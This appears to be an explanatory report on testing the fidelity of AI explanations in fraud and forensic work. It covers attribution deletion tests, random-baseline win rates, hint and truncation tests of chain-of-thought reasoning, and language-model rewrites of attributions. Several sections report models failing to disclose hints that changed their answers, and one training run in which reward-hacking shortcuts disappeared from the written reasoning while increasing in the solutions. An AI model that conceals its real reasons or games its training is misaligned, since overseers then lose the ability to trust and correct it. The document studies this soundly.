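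They argue more firmly that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, because an applicant wants to know where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but the researchers' illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on every factor.

### Choosing a measure for an investigation

The same reasoning applies to a flagged email. If a court hears that the system flagged a message *because of* certain words, the claim is that the flag depends on those words, so comprehensiveness is the relevant test. With a threshold of 0.6, deleting the account highlight lowers the score to 0.35 and removes the flag, but deleting the deadline highlight leaves the score at 0.80 and the email still flagged. A witness who told the court that the deadline caused the flag would be wrong, even though the deadline highlight has a sufficiency of 0.02.

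Sufficiency matters more to an analyst whose queue displays only the highlighted words, because the analyst needs to know that the model would give those words alone the same score as the full message.

When a suspicious phrase turns out to be innocent, such as a new account that the supplier confirms by phone, an investigator can use a counterfactual test to check whether the model would still flag the message without it. Deleting one phrase at a time can miss evidence when either of two phrases is enough to trigger the flag, so investigators should test suspicious phrases together as well as separately. An ordinary payment request that narrowly escapes the flag is a better reference for these tests than an empty message.

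Whoever runs the test should choose the measure before seeing the results, because with eight available, a supplier could find one that gives almost any highlight a good score. Publishing results from several measures side by side at least shows when they disagree. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this with four measures on six language models, but uses only seven prompts.

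### Text that nobody would write

Most of these tests share LIME's problem with deleted words. The score may fall because the deletion broke the sentence rather than because the evidence is missing.

Deletion tests can also err in the other direction. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them unsuitable for language models, which may keep predicting a reviewer's opinion after every word of praise or criticism has been deleted. Rezaee and colleagues found the same problem with generated biographies. When they deleted the most influential sentences from the prompt, the new text often still supported the original statement, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. Low comprehensiveness may therefore mean that the highlight was wrong or that the model did not need the passage. An investigator would want to know about the second possibility in a well-publicised case,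 which the model may have learned about in training.

Researchers have proposed at least five repairs:

- **Several kinds of removal.** *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages the results of cutting a word out, hiding it from the model's attention and replacing it with a mask symbol. The average depends less on any one kind of damage, but all three inputs are still unnatural.
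- **Discounting strange inputs.** *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) works with images and multiplies each score by a rating of how normal the altered image looks.
- **Fluent rewriting.** *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses an editing model to replace the highlighted words, so that the text stays within the range the tested model normally handles. The ranking of highlight methods was consistent under this editing but differed significantly under deletion and masking.
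- **Partial removal.** Some tests blank out words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attributions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with high average attributions, because more of the text survives. They rescale the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Their own method then did well on a version of comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on the matching version of sufficiency.
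- **Training the model on gaps.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats a deletion test as valid only if the model saw similar gaps during training. A related method, F-Fidelity, adjusts an existing model until it can cope with them.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that F-Fidelity tests a model adjusted to handle damaged text, when an auditor needs to know about the model in use. In a forensic case, a defence lawyer would presumably raise the same objection if the explanation had been tested on a modified copy of the system that flagged the client.

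### Comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty test, without changing the model, whether the highlighted words preserve its score better than randomly chosen words do. They keep the highlighted words, remove the rest, and measure how much of the original score remains after subtracting the score for an empty input. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that preserve less of the score than the highlighted words do.

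In their example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. "Gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72 and an empty input scores 0.50, so the two words preserve $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)=79\%$ of the full phrase's gain over the empty input. They beat 46 of the 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%. If the tester fills the gaps with words from other reviews instead of leaving them empty, the win rate drops to 68%.

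This comparison would be a good test of the deadline highlight. If most five-word fragments of the email score about 0.9, a sufficiency of 0.02 is nothing special.

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient highlights on seven language models and four English tasks. When fidelity was measured by deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of highlight type, model and task had win rates below 50%, which is worse than random. Most of these used gradient highlights, some of which gave the most weight to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

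Changing how words were removed could also reverse the result. For one Llama model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention highlights had a win rate of 86% when words were deleted and 43% when they were replaced with other words. For a Qwen model on the same task, the win rate was about 77% with either method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating the gap as uncertainty, which seems right for anything that might reach a court.

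On the sentence task, the win rate had almost no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) with how closely the highlight matched the words that people had marked. An experienced detective's agreement with a highlight is therefore poor evidence of its fidelity. High raw comprehensiveness is also weaker evidence than it looks. Basu and Chakraborty applied the random comparison to written reasoning steps from ten frontier models and found that removing almost anything damaged the output. The comparison contradicted the raw comprehensiveness score in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those the raw score was the more favourable one.

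### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a way to handle damaged inputs that needs more computation. The tester ranks the parts of every input in the dataset by importance, removes the top share from each, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The new model has learned from inputs with the same gaps, so a fall in accuracy must come from the lost information. The tester repeats the training five times for each explanation method and level of removal.

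Redundant information can keep accuracy from falling when a model is trained without the highlighted evidence. If fraudulent emails usually contain both "new account" and "updated bank details", a model trained without the first phrase can learn to use the second. Its accuracy stays high, even though the original model may have relied on "new account".

ROAR also tests a series of retrained models instead of the original one. According to *GANMEX* (2020), its scores therefore indicate which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses. A developer could use ROAR to choose between highlight methods for a small classifier. It cannot explain why one email scored 0.92, and few police forces could afford to retrain a large language model dozens of times.

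### Stability, and the early tests in security

Highlights that change each time someone runs the tool will not withstand cross-examination. Palikhe and colleagues describe two checks by Ding and Koehn, which test whether attributions stay similar when the input changes slightly and across models that behave alike. Stability is necessary for most investigative purposes, but it is easy to achieve without fidelity, since a program that always highlighted the first five words would be perfectly stable.

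Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, brought stability and several other tests together for malware detectors and similar systems. They proposed six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | The score falls quickly when the tester removes the top-ranked features |
| Sparsity | Only a few features receive high relevance, so an analyst can look at them all |
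| Completeness | The method returns a meaningful explanation for every possible input |
| Stability | Repeated runs give the same top features |
| Efficiency | The explanation arrives without delaying the analyst |
| Robustness | An attacker cannot separate the explanation from the prediction |

Warnecke and colleagues applied six explanation methods to four detectors, two for Android malware, one for malicious PDFs and one for vulnerable code. LIME, SHAP and a security-specific method called LEMNA, which all rely on random alterations of the input, gave unstable results. On average, two runs of LIME on the same input shared only 35% of their top features, and two runs of SHAP shared 28%. The three methods that use the network's internals gave identical results every time. Some of the instability probably came from the small number of alterations, since LIME was run with 500 and some inputs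 had hundreds of thousands of features.

Completeness was also poor. For more than 65% of the samples in one Android dataset, random changes so rarely turned a harmless app into a suspicious one that these methods had almost no contrasting examples from which to build an explanation. The explanations were still useful to developers. For example, they revealed that the PDF detector was counting US-letter-sized boxes, which are very unlikely to be related to malware.

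Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network one layer at a time. Their criteria remain more useful than this recommendation, because the detectors they tested had four to six layers and neither method works on a model available only through an API. One of the criteria, descriptive accuracy, is a deletion test that doesn't compare the result with random deletions. ERASER applied the same idea to text a year later, and much of the research since has been about when a fall in the score can be trusted.

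### Tests with a known answer

Testers who already know what the model used can check a highlight against it, without inferring it from deletions. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) created such cases in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* by giving models passages that contradict what they learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it must have used the passage, so a good highlight should mark "Ankara".

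The study tested four highlighting methods on five open language models and four datasets. Three of the methods were masking one word at a time, integrated gradients and attention. The study introduced the fourth, MechLight, which finds the attention head (one of many small units that move information between words) that did most to favour the chosen answer over its rival, then highlights the words that head weighted most heavily.

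The score for locating the answer is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the answer word always comes first in the list of highlighted words, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on. With one contradictory passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for masking, while attention averaged 0.147. With two contradictory passages, MechLight averaged 0.526, integrated gradients 0.436 and attention 0.162. Even the best method typically put the answer second or third.

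The highlights were worse at showing whether the model had used the passage or its memory. Knowing the five strongest highlight scores typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which it had used with masking, 17% with MechLight, and 9% with integrated gradients or attention. Integrated gradients, the top method for malware detectors, could often find the right word but gave little sign of whether the model had relied on the passage.

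All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew, which matters for investigations because case files are long and contain many documents. With two long passages, masking and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and attention and MechLight the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used. When Sun and colleagues examined failures on long texts, they often found highlights on a name or description next to the answer, which an investigator could easily mistake for the evidence.

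Comprehensiveness would not have reliably identified attention as the worst method overall at locating the answer. On the larger Qwen model with one passage, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets that Sun and colleagues report, but on the larger Pythia model it had the lowest. The largest models in the study had 7 billion parameters and gave short answers copied from a single passage, so the exact figures may not hold for a frontier model summarising a phone's contents. Long summaries that combine several messages are a harder problem, and there is not yet a known right answer to test them against.

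### What a manager can conclude from a score

Suppose a supplier tests its product on 1,000 of the company's past emails. Deleting the highlighted words lowers the fraud score by 0.40 on average, while deleting the same number of random words lowers it by 0.10. The manager can conclude that, for similar emails, the score usually depends far more on the highlighted words than on the others. This is a good reason to prefer the product to a rival whose score falls by an average of only 0.15 when its highlighted words are deleted from the same emails.

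The conclusion is weaker if any part of the comparison is missing. Without the random words as a baseline, much of the 0.40 could come from broken sentences. If the supplier ran the test on film reviews or an earlier version of the model, the result may not apply to payment requests today. The manager also cannot compare one supplier's comprehensiveness score with another's sufficiency score.

The highlight can also be wrong for individual emails even when the average score is good. If a large payment or a prosecution depends on one message, someone should test the highlight on that message, since the effort is small compared with the consequences of freezing a contract. Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes two extra runs of the model, and comparing the highlight with 50 random ones takes 50 more runs for one measure or 100 for both.

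The manager still needs a separate count of how often the flags are right.

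## Can a model's written account of its own reasoning be tested?

A tester can delete a highlighted phrase and see how far the score falls. Written reasons are harder to test because they can leave out whatever mattered most, including something elsewhere in the prompt. Researchers address this in three main ways: they plant a known influence, interfere with the written reasoning, or rewrite the explanation to see whether the answer changes to match.

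### Planting a hint

Suppose a fraud unit has 200 payment emails that its model has classified as legitimate. A tester adds one line to the prompt, "A senior investigator suspects fraud", and runs all 200 again. The model's answer changes to "fraud" for 60 of them. The tester reads the explanations for those 60 and finds that 15 mention the investigator's suspicion, a disclosure rate of 25%.

Some answers would have switched without the hint, because a model's output is partly random and sensitive to small changes in the prompt. If a neutral line of the same length switches 10 answers, the hint accounts for about 50 of the 60, and the disclosure rate is nearer 15 in 50, or 30%. The other 140 emails are left out of the rate because the hint didn't change their answers, so there was no influence to disclose.

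*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this test well known. In one version, a multiple-choice question followed worked examples whose correct option was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. These hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Of 426 explanations reviewed that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias, and the others argued for the wrong option on its merits.

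Reasoning models do better, but not well enough to rely on. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity wasn't the cause. Both models are now old, so an agency would need to test the one it uses.

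Real case files contain many hints, such as an officer's theory, an earlier analyst's label or a risk score from another system. If any of these changes the model's answer and the explanation cites only the wording of the email, a detective will mistake the output for independent support when it partly reflects the detective's own suspicion.

The test works better for catching omissions than for confirming that an explanation is complete. A model that mentions the investigator's suspicion every time may still fail to mention the supplier's foreign name when the name influenced its answer.

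### Cutting or editing the reasoning

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so a tester can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the main tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the simplest, truncation, the tester saves the model's reasoning, cuts it off after each step in turn, and makes the model answer from what is left.

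Suppose two models call the email fraudulent after writing the same three steps: the email names a new account, that account differs from the one on file, and the sender discourages a phone call.

| Reasoning left in place | First model's answer | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fraud | Legitimate |
| Step 1 | Fraud | Legitimate |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Fraud | Fraud |
| Steps 1 to 3 | Fraud | Fraud |

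The first model gives the same answer without any written reasoning, so the steps made no difference to its answer. The second model's answer changes when the comparison with the account on file appears in its reasoning, so an investigator has much better grounds for treating that step as a reason for the answer.

In the editing test, the tester replaces step 2 with the false statement that the account matches the one on file, then lets the model continue from there. If the answer is still "fraud", the step may not have mattered, or the model may have corrected it by comparing it with the email. Someone therefore has to read the continuation before counting the result as a failure. *RFEval*, which inserts reasoning for a wrong answer, is a recent test of this type.

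Lanham and colleagues also reworded the reasoning to test whether its benefit came from its particular phrasing, and replaced it with meaningless filler to test whether the benefit came just from the extra computation. Neither explained the benefit. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. On most of the tasks they studied, the answers of larger, more capable models depended on it less.

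The written steps may still be accurate if truncating them leaves the answer unchanged. The first model could have made the same comparison internally before it wrote anything, so its written reasoning could describe that comparison accurately without being needed to reach the answer. Truncation cannot distinguish such a description from an explanation composed to fit the answer, but a hint test sometimes can, because the tester knows what changed the answer.

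Models may be doing more of this computation outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Lindsey also observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing down the steps. Together, these suggest that the 2023 tests, if run on the newest models, may find even less dependence on the text.

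### Rewriting the explanation

A self-explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, so truncating the explanation can't change the answer. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, adapted from earlier work by Madsen and colleagues. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. The explanation is then edited as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a new session, the model receives the original question and the edited explanation. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to the answer that the edited version supports.

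In the email example, a tester might change the sentence "The message names a new account" in the model's written reasoning to "The message names the account already on file". The model passes if it then answers "legitimate".

One test edits a claim in the model's explanation and checks whether the answer changes to match. Passing shows that the answer follows the explanation the model is given, but does not necessarily show that the original explanation described what produced the first answer. A model that accepted any confident text would pass every time, even when its first answer came from a planted hint. A model that checked the edited claim against the email and rejected it would fail, although an investigator would much prefer that model.

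Dhaini and colleagues compared this test with a second measure, which averages three scores. The scores are based on whether the explanation contains the answers to questions generated from it, whether the prediction changes when the explanation is rewritten, and whether the model detects that information is missing once the important keywords are removed. The two measures gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations.

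Part of that conflict comes from the scoring, because the second measure counts only the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful. If the rewriting test passed three-quarters of them, the two measures would disagree on at least half, however good both were. The explanations were also unusual, because the study was about choosing examples for prompts. The models had answered these questions wrongly, and the researchers then gave them the correct answers to explain. The figure of one half may therefore not apply to ordinary self-explanations, but a supplier that advertises "faithful explanations" based on one of these measures has shown little.

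### Training can remove a reason from the text

Disclosure can also change during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines reward hacking, which means earning a good grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

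Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The vocabulary stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from a single pair of runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

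A forensic supplier could plausibly do the same thing by accident. If its staff train a model to produce tidy, professional reasoning and mark down any passage that mentions guessing or relying on the officer's theory, the model may keep doing both without mentioning either. Buyers should ask whether the supplier graded the reasoning during training, and should repeat the hint test after each update.

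### Reading a model's reasoning about forensic evidence

*Hey GPT-OSS, Looks Like You Got It* (Michelet, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reading a model's chain of thought helps a person understand and check its answer. The researchers, at the University of Augsburg, used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. A police laboratory can run it on its own hardware, so no evidence leaves the building and all of the reasoning is visible.

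They wrote one prompt for each of four tasks:

- Decide whether a long chat is relevant to a drug investigation. The chat was really about the television series *Breaking Bad*, with the title removed.
- Read the commands typed on a suspect's laptop, then say whether it launched an attack and against which server.
- Design a method for finding out where a murder suspect's phone was on a given day.
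- Use a computer's activity log to decide whether an employee stole a secret recipe, and whether the machine was offline at the time.

The model answered each prompt at low, medium and high reasoning levels, which control how much it writes before answering. It ran five times per prompt at each level, four times with some randomness and once without, for 60 runs in total. Two runs hit the length limit and were excluded from the analysis.

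Three evaluators divided the reasoning into steps by hand and counted the problems. A factual error was a false statement about the evidence or about forensics. A logical error was a bad inference, such as "We don't see a file copy event. The file was probably copied." An incoherence was an inference made before the text had given grounds for it. They also counted steps that contributed nothing. The paper reports scores instead of raw counts, and the scores convert to the following rates.

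| Task | Factual errors per 100 steps | Logical errors | Incoherences | Unnecessary steps | Expected parts of the answer that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious chat | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 19.3 | 100% |
| Laptop commands | 0.7 | 3.5 | 28.2 | 6.2 | 100% |
| Investigation method | 16.2 | 1.2 | 21.4 | 17.6 | 16% |
| Activity log | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 11.1 | 60% |
| All tasks | 4.5 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 13.7 | 69% |

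(The paper's own table appears to have the headings for logic and coherence the wrong way round. The figures here follow its discussion of the results.)

The model rarely made factual errors when it was given the evidence, but often did when it had to rely on general knowledge of forensics. In the phone task, it often named a data analysis program as the tool for copying data, and recommended a write-blocker, which prevents changes to a disk but is of no practical use with a smartphone.

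The model's reasoning scored best overall at the medium reasoning level. At the low level, the model often answered the laptop question with no evidence, and about half of the steps in those runs were incoherent. At the high level, it repeated itself so much that more than half of the steps in the randomised chat runs were unnecessary. Answers did not improve at the high level, but on the chat and laptop tasks they could not have, because every analysed answer was already right.

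Michelet and colleagues also plotted reasoning scores against answer scores and found no clear relationship. The activity log task had the best reasoning of the four tasks but produced only 60% of the expected answer, while the laptop task had the most incoherent reasoning and perfect answers. With only four prompts, differences in task difficulty could hide a real relationship, but these results give no reason to treat a tidy argument as a sign that the conclusion is right.

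The activity log is the best argument for reading the reasoning anyway. The log did not contain enough evidence to prove the theft, but the prompt required a yes or no. In every run, the model's answer agreed with the company's suspicion. The chain of thought often included doubts that the answer omitted. At one point it set a reason for "no", that nothing confirmed the disconnection, against a reason for "yes", that nothing showed internet use. Reading the reasoning would have given an investigator grounds to reject an answer that, on its own, appeared to confirm the theft.

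The evaluators judged whether each step was accurate, logical and relevant. This measures the quality of the reasoning but not its fidelity, because they did not remove or change a step to see whether the answer depended on it. In the laptop runs, the model often named its conclusion at the start based on a few commands, then added evidence and returned to the same conclusion. The later evidence may have had no effect on the answer, and truncating the reasoning would show whether it did. The activity-log prompt already contains a hint, the company's suspicion, so running it again without the hint would show how far the suspicion, rather than the log, produced the "yes". Since the model runs locally, a laboratory could do both tests in an afternoon.

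Michelet and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought can help a person check an answer but does not explain how the model produced it, and they advise against presenting it in court as an explanation. They tested only one small model, and two of the four tasks used text generated by another model. The evaluators also divided the work between them, so some of the differences between runs may come from who did the scoring. These limitations do not affect the advice about court, because even high quality scores would not have shown that the chain of thought reflected how the model produced its answer.

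### Explanations that match the attack

Security logs allow a stricter check on correctness, because researchers can stage an attack and record exactly what they did. For *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues assembled 51 scenarios of malicious and harmless activity, some recorded in their own laboratory and some from a public dataset. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for attacks and wrote a "deliberation" before each verdict.

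For each attack a model found, another model compared the first model's explanation with a description of what the attacker had really done, and scored it from 1 to 5. Explanations scored higher if they mentioned the right behaviour and files, and lower if they included contradictions or irrelevant details.

| Task | Average explanation score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether an alert is a real attack | 3.79 |
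| Finding data theft | 4.23 |
| Finding ways the attacker could keep access | 4.42 |
| Finding movement to other machines | 4.64 |

Two of the researchers rated 30 of the explanations. They agreed moderately with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the judging model agreed slightly better with their consensus, at 0.58. Its scores averaged 0.2 points lower than theirs. The model's scores are reliable enough to show that most of these explanations described the right attack, but probably not to distinguish a 4.2 from a 4.4.

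The scores measure correctness, because each explanation is compared with the attack and not with whatever the model's verdict depended on. A model could flag a log because of one odd file name, then score 5 for accurately describing the attack that such a file usually belongs to. Nobody tested for this by, for example, renaming the file and checking whether the verdict changed.

The scores also cover only the cases that the models got right. GPT-5 has a perfect 5.00 for movement between machines, but it found only 2 of the 24 such attacks in the processed logs that all five models received. The scores also exclude false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 portions of harmless log in the public dataset, and GPT-5 flagged 12. An analyst has to read the explanations of false alarms too, and can't tell in advance which explanations the 3.79 score applies to.

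Anand and colleagues separately examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the written reasoning relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs", and in 17 it cited the sequence of events. The reasoning was consistent with the logs, so an analyst who checked would have confirmed the task's name and might have escalated a harmless event. Four of the 19, including a change to an email program's spam settings, were arguably worth an analyst's attention regardless of their official label.

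A fidelity test would be easy and useful here. If replacing "clear_logs" with a neutral name removes the flag, the explanation was faithful, and the model has a weakness its developers can fix. If the flag stays, the name was not necessary for it, and the analyst should look for another reason.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues think the usual fidelity tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They base this on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a single language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice. The second is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar, but removing a comma can change a model's answer, so a changed answer may reflect the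 comma more than the reasoning. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, but a language model may ignore the input altogether.

They add that altered text can make a model refuse to answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Machine-written edits may also leave patterns in the text that the model responds to instead of the meaning.

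These are good reasons to distrust a single run of a test, but weaker reasons to give up testing. Repeating the test shows how much the answers vary by chance, and making a harmless edit, like adding the neutral line in the hint test, shows how much any edit would change them. The objection about ignored input even supports testing, because Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an explanation credits a phrase and the answer stays the same without it, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Such tests can identify some unfaithful explanations, but none can confirm that an explanation is faithful.

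They propose judging self-explanations by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make informed decisions and take effective action. A model could put a technical explanation into plain language or present arguments for a person to weigh, and several models could argue different sides. In their medical example, the model lists the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and the doctor decides. They suggest evaluating this with experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanations. Their position paper reports no such experiment.

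They propose that explanations should be actionable as well as faithful, and they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. But if the available tests can't establish fidelity, nobody can tell which explanations are safe to act on, and the proposal can't work.

An investigator who has checked a claim about the case, such as that an account number is unfamiliar, can safely act on it whether or not it influenced the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments, which makes sense for this kind of work as long as the claims are checkable and someone has time to check them.

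The concession applies fully when the claim is about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want self-explanations to help auditors examine automated decisions and help affected people contest them. A supplier whose payments the system keeps blocking needs to know what triggers the block. If the explanation cites the supplier's new bank account when the cause was an old fraud label in the file, the supplier will send proof of the bank change, but the label will still be in the file when the next payment is processed.

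## What is lost when an explanation is rewritten for a manager or a court?

A language model's account of its own reasons is hard to check because there is nothing reliable to compare it with. Many developers therefore use a detector or an attribution method to supply the reasons, and a language model only to put them into words. Anyone can then compare the text with the output of the detector or attribution method.

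For the fraud email, the record would contain the score of 0.92, the threshold of 0.6, and the Shapley values of the two suspicious phrases, 0.335 for "new account" and 0.235 for "Do not call". A language model is told to explain this record to a manager and add nothing. A good explanation would be: "The system gave this email a fraud score of 0.92, and it flags emails that score 0.6 or more. The mention of a new account raised the score most, followed by the request not to call."

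Comparing the rewritten explanation with the record tests only the wording. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) checks such texts automatically but assumes that the attributions reflect the model perfectly. If the attributions are wrong, an accurate rewrite repeats the mistake, so someone still has to run deletion tests on the original highlight.

### Faults in a rewrite of the email

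| Sentence in the rewrite | Fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "The system flagged this email because it names a new account." | It omits "Do not call" | List the reasons in the record and look for each one in the text |
| "The sender refuses calls because a call would expose him." | It invents a cause, since the record contains nothing about the sender's motives | Match every claim to an entry in the record and delete claims that have none |
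| "This email is a fraud." | It turns a probability into a certainty | Require the score and a plain statement of how often such emails are genuine |
| "The new account raised the score by 0.92." | It uses a real number in the wrong role | Compare each number with the entry it describes |

The remaining sentence is true, but a manager who reads it won't learn that the sender discouraged a phone call, which is the easiest way to check the account.

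Rewriting an explanation can introduce causes that the original did not establish, which is especially dangerous in forensic reports. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between the input and the prediction, and cannot prove that a suspect acted with malicious intent. A witness can tell a court that the words "new account" raised the model's score, but not that they show what the sender intended.

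An agency may need several versions of the same explanation. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces separate texts for doctors, patients and data scientists from one fixed record of each prediction. One language model plans the text, another writes it, and a third reviews it and can send it back up to twice. In a stroke-risk case, the reviewing model rejected a text for a patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had lowered the score. The same design would suit an investigator, a manager and a court, but the reviewing model can also make mistakes.

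### Rules that ordinary software can enforce

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, used six fixed rules instead of a reviewing model. The incidents were unexpected readings from simulated industrial sensors, such as the level of a tank. Statistical detectors first decided whether the process had changed, the instrument had failed or something had corrupted the data on the way, or left the cause undetermined. A language model then received the decision with its evidence and wrote a short explanation. The operator saw the text only if it met all six conditions:

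- It had the required format.
- It named the cause that the detectors had chosen.
- Every number in it appeared in the evidence, allowing for rounding.
- The check it recommended suited that cause.
- No sentence asserted a different cause.
- It was no longer than 80 words.

If a text failed, the operator saw a standard template filled in with the detectors' findings.

Four open models each explained 260 incidents, one of them through two software frameworks, producing 1,300 texts. Of these, 1,296 passed and the other four lacked a closing bracket. None of the 1,300 contained an invented number or a cause other than the detectors'.

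The rules were easy to pass partly because a text could be accurate while containing almost no information. The smallest model often produced sentences such as "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", and only 14% of its texts quoted a measurement from the evidence. The largest model quoted one in 65% of its texts, but took about 15 seconds per text instead of a quarter of a second. For the fraud email, "This message has features associated with fraud" would pass similar rules, but the manager would learn nothing from it.

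Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted texts and judged 46 of them faithful to the evidence. All four failures came from the same model, which described kinds of instrument fault that the evidence did not support. Klymenko was the only rater, had also built the system, and rated fairly leniently. Two texts gave the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the length of the fault, and Klymenko noted this but did not mark them unfaithful. Even if every rating were correct, 46 out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate of faithful texts between about 81% and 97%.

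The rules also require accepted texts to repeat the detectors' mistakes. The detectors identified the right cause in 234 of the 260 incidents (90%). In the other 26, every accepted text explained the wrong cause.

The language models would have been much worse than the detectors at choosing the cause. They were right in 47% to 59% of incidents when given the detectors' evidence without the verdict, and in 5% to 41% when given only the raw readings. The model that was best at correcting the detectors fixed 9 of their 26 errors, but its answers also differed from 89 of their 234 correct decisions.

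This is good evidence for leaving the decision to the detectors in this system. It is weaker evidence about investigations, because Klymenko generated the incidents with a simulation from the same project as the detectors, and none was a security incident. The largest language model had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a frontier model has. Language models may also do better with a suspicious email than with sensor statistics, because they were trained on text.

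### When an attribution goes against common sense

Klymenko's rules would not catch an explanation that reverses the direction of a reason's effect. Language models make this mistake most often when the true direction sounds wrong. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied this mistake with 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, employment and education. For each prediction, five language models received the three largest SHAP values and wrote an explanation for the person affected.

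The models stated at least 90% of the facts about people correctly on every dataset. They differed much more in how often they gave the right direction for a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4% and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. Even at the best rate, about four of every 100 explanations could contain a reversed reason, since each explanation gives three reasons.

Most of the reversals (86%) presented something in the person's favour as a reason against them. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described this correctly, presumably because having no account sounds like a bad sign. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". A manager would be unlikely to question one, because it fits what the manager expects.

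The models also made up reasons when the record did not support the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing, but the system had assigned remedial classes. Two Mistral models then presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". A model could also invent reasons for an email flagged on weak grounds, and the investigator would lose a useful sign that the flag was a mistake.

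These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, having one to five years' experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction of the most important reason for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex from GPT-4o mini would not fix this, because the length of experience triggers the error.

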